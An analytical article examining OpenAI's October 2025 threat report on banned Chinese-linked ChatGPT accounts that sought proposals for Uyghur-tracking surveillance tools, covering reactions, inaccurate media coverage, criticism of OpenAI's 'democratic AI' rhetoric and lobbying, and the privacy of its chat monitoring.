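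In the remarks CNN quoted, Liu did not address the specific findings, including the two proposals. He did not discuss the Uyghurs or explain whether any of the rules he listed would stop police from tracking train passengers by ethnicity. "Groundless" implies a denial, but Chinese officials routinely use such language. In June 2025 the foreign ministry told Reuters there was "no basis" for an earlier set of OpenAI's claims, according to Tech Monitor. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says* quotes the embassy's response to another threat report a year later. The embassy opposed "any groundless attacks or smears" while admitting that it was not familiar with the research.

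So Liu's reply is very weak evidence that OpenAI was wrong. OpenAI had not named an agency or a province, though, so the embassy may have had nothing to check.

### Uyghur groups and other governments

The World Uyghur Congress, an umbrella organisation for Uyghurs in exile, included the case in its weekly brief. ANI's *China's tech tyranny unveiled*, an Indian news agency's account of the brief dated 10 October, repeats OpenAI's main findings and mentions "renewed concerns" about digital repression. The article contains no new evidence and no demand of OpenAI or any government. Most of it covers the Congress's other activities that week. On 8 October, for example, its executive chair, Rushan Abbas, attended a Washington reception for Mark Walker, the nominee for US ambassador for religious freedom, but ANI did not report any discussion of ChatGPT there.

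The Uyghur Human Rights Project, a research and advocacy group, listed CNN's story as one of seven featured items in the 2–15 October edition of its fortnightly reading list, *The Uyghur Reader* (2025), and linked to OpenAI's report. The other items included France's prosecution of the Uyghur scholar Dilnur Reyhan after Chinese embassy staff complained about her protest, and A$246 million in Asian Development Bank contracts for a company linked to Uyghur forced labour. Campaigners could pressure an institution named in each of those two stories. On 8 October, the Uyghur Times (2025) also reported on the bans.

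There is no easily found response to the Uyghur case from the US Congress, a government other than China's or a general human rights organisation, though somebody may well have raised it in a hearing or a social media post. The case would have been hard to act on. A legislator who wanted sanctions, for instance, would have needed the name of a company or police force, and OpenAI gave neither.

### Why would a Chinese official ask ChatGPT?

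OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told CNN that there was "a push" within China to get better at using AI for "large-scale things like surveillance and monitoring". This may be true, but the October report is weak evidence for it, since OpenAI said the activity was individual use and offered only a limited snapshot.

Nimmo said more that evening at an online event hosted by OpenAI. The event page, OpenAI's *Virtual Event*, lists Jim Sciutto, who co-wrote the CNN story, as the moderator. The CNN story does not mention his role. Sciutto suggested that China had been tracking Uyghurs for years "but now they're using AI to do so", which goes well beyond OpenAI's findings. Nimmo replied that the user had only wanted help with the paperwork. He imagined someone in a rush, or not very confident as a writer, who needed to produce "kind of a pitch".

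In the transcript, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), Nimmo also gave more detail about the user with the warning model. He said the evidence pointed to somebody in China working for a government entity. The written report had qualified the government link with "likely" and had not given the user's location. He also believed the plans covered both plane and train bookings, where the report had said "transport bookings". These were spoken remarks, so the written wording is probably a better guide to how confident OpenAI was.

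Nimmo acknowledged that OpenAI could not tell whether the tool existed, but reasoned that if the user was only drawing up plans, "they haven't got it yet". That is reasonable, but police also write proposals to expand or replace systems they already have. He also assumed that the user meant to run the tool on a different AI model, though the written report was worded more cautiously on this point.

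### How accurate was the coverage?

CNN put the Uyghur case near the top of its story, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* does not mention Uyghurs. It describes the Chinese accounts in much the same terms as the report's executive summary, which refers to proposals for monitoring "social media conversations". Neither the summary nor OpenAI's announcement mentions Uyghurs, so journalists who read only the summary would have missed the case.

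CNN also got an important detail wrong when it described a tool for analysing the movements and police records of "the Uyghur minority and other 'high-risk' people". OpenAI had described a single category, people classed as both Uyghur-related and high-risk. CNN's broader version would include a Uyghur accountant whom the police had never considered a risk, and a Han Chinese drug user with no connection to Uyghurs. OpenAI's English is slightly ambiguous, which may explain the mistake, but in the Chinese name both descriptions apply to the same people. ANI and the Uyghur Human Rights Project both wrote of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" groups, so the same error, or a similar one, reached Uyghur groups' own readers.

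Other outlets exaggerated what the users had done with ChatGPT. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI bans Chinese, North Korean hacker accounts using ChatGPT to launch surveillance* is wrong, since OpenAI reported no surveillance through ChatGPT, but the bullet points under it correctly mention proposals. Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT* has a headline about using ChatGPT "to create" surveillance tools, but its text describes project plans and promotional materials. It also includes OpenAI's statement that it could not verify whether a Chinese government entity had used the probe, as does Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*.

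OpenAI is partly to blame for headlines like Engadget's. The company put both proposals under the heading "Developing tools for large-scale monitoring" and wrote that some accounts "appeared to be attempting to use ChatGPT to develop tools". It explained only further down that the users had wanted designs and publicity, or a general proposal.

The Washington Times (2025) made a similar mistake on 16 October, when it reported that the Chinese had "ordered ChatGPT to develop a software tool" to spot travelling Uyghurs. It contradicted this in the next paragraph, correctly saying that the user had asked only for a proposal. The newspaper added that this was "likely to avoid setting off software monitoring", a motive that OpenAI never suggested. That motive is also doubtful, because a user worried about detection would be unlikely to type "High-Risk Uyghur-Related" in full.

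The newspaper asked other AI companies whether they had seen anything similar. Google pointed to its January report, which described Chinese hackers using its Gemini model for reconnaissance and to troubleshoot code. Microsoft declined to comment, and xAI did not respond. OpenAI also did not respond when the newspaper asked about the report.

The Technology Express' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Over China Surveillance Links* made the opposite error, saying of the probe that "the investigation confirmed that the tool was never built". OpenAI had not confirmed this, and had left open the possibility that the government was already using the probe.

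### "Democratic AI" and OpenAI's interests

Before October, critics were already objecting to the phrase "democratic AI", which OpenAI had used in its March 2025 submission to the White House. In *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), the Internet Governance Project called that submission "neo-mercantilist", meaning it treated trade and technology as tools of American state power, and argued that OpenAI wanted to become a national champion "promoted and protected by the state".

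In the submission, OpenAI also tied the phrase to things it wanted for itself. It argued that if American companies could not train on copyrighted material while Chinese developers could, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *OpenAI #11* that the copyright position was defensible, but he objected to the suggestion that authoritarians would triumph if OpenAI didn't get its way.

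In May 2025 OpenAI started offering to help other countries build data centres, again in the name of democratic AI. It said that many governments had asked for help, and that it could spread AI that protects "long-standing democratic principles". The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he wanted the whole world to use American chips and services like ChatGPT. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, asked whether this would serve democracy or just export a profit-driven business "under a patriotic banner".

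Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a similar criticism of OpenAI's threat reports. Her Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 post, *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, discusses the June 2025 report and an NPR story on it that cited only OpenAI and its employee Nimmo. She argues that OpenAI helps its lobbying against regulation by presenting itself as the good guy against an evil China, because companies often warn that rules would hold America back. She also thinks this framing distracts from OpenAI's responsibility for making the technology and from harms closer to home, such as fraud and chatbots that worsen people's mental health.

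Some of this fits the October report well. OpenAI writes in it that China "is making real progress in advancing its autocratic version of AI", and the Washington Times repeated the claim in its second paragraph. But the chapter's examples don't support that claim. If anything, an official's use of an American chatbot for help with a proposal is a small sign that the Chinese alternatives were not good enough, or at least not more convenient.

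Bender's charge of Sinophobia is less persuasive in the Uyghur case, where the likely victims were people in China and OpenAI attributed the request to someone connected to the government. The report also covers Russian propaganda and scams from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. It includes several facts that make the case less alarming, such as that the use seemed to be individual and that the model had not been asked to do any monitoring. OpenAI would probably have left these out if it had only wanted to frighten Washington.

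OpenAI's interests are more of a worry in its June 2026 report, which describes a covert campaign, probably from China, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI needs many data centres, and people have ordinary reasons to oppose them, so it gains if the public associates such complaints with Beijing. OpenAI acknowledged that the debate was legitimate. Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, reported that OpenAI also nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, to a record $2.22 million, though its rival Anthropic spent $3.53 million. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* argues that this lobbying often conflicts with the company's democratic rhetoric.

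None of these critics showed that OpenAI had invented or distorted the Uyghur case. Their arguments better support doubts about how OpenAI chooses which cases to publish.

### What about American agencies?

CNN asked OpenAI whether it knew of US military or intelligence agencies using ChatGPT for hacking. OpenAI did not answer directly but referred CNN to its policy on using AI in support of democracy. Lyngaas and Sciutto noted that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and cyber defence unit, had approved a plan to "accelerate adoption" of AI. Former officials told them the command was still exploring how to use AI in offensive operations, including to exploit flaws in software that foreign targets use.

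OpenAI's evasion proves little, because the company may not have known or may have had to keep a customer's work secret. Hacking a foreign military is very different from tracking members of a persecuted minority, so OpenAI could help with one and ban the other without contradicting itself.

But that defence rests on what the user is doing, whereas OpenAI justified these bans under its national security rules, which depend largely on whether the company has approved the work. OpenAI would have given CNN a stronger answer by saying that it banned the Uyghur proposal because the proposal singled people out by ethnicity, and that it would refuse the same request from an American agency.

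No case study in OpenAI's October report concerns a Western government. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is because no Western agency broke OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI approved such agencies' work in advance, or because it looked less hard for abuses by its own government.

### Reading private chats

OpenAI could report these requests only because it can examine what people type into ChatGPT. On the day the report came out, Gizmodo described a "tightrope" between preventing misuse and reassuring users about their privacy. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed the company to use prompts to prevent illegal activity or misuse, and that it relies on automated systems and human reviewers. Two days later, Çıtak (2025), in *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals*, stressed that users can opt out of having their conversations train future models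 but not out of monitoring.

Bender had made the objection more forcefully in her post about the June report. OpenAI can search its own records without the warrant a government agency often needs to read private messages, and voters can't replace the company as they can a government. She points out that the records include whatever users type about other people.

OpenAI replies that it focuses on patterns of behaviour to avoid disrupting ordinary users. This should help it ban fewer innocent people. For example, a researcher who pastes in the name of the warning model and asks for a translation should avoid a ban if the rest of the account looks like research. But it does little to protect privacy, since OpenAI has to examine more of someone's conversations to find a pattern than to judge a single message.

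OpenAI's monitoring also extends beyond suspects. The company estimates that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to commit them, and it could hardly know this without analysing the chats of people who had done nothing wrong. Nimmo said at the event that the company was looking at the volume of questions about possible scams and "not looking at who's doing it".

In the Uyghur case, OpenAI closed accounts and published a paraphrase without naming anyone. In other cases, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI may report a user to the police if a human reviewer decides that the user poses an imminent threat to someone else.
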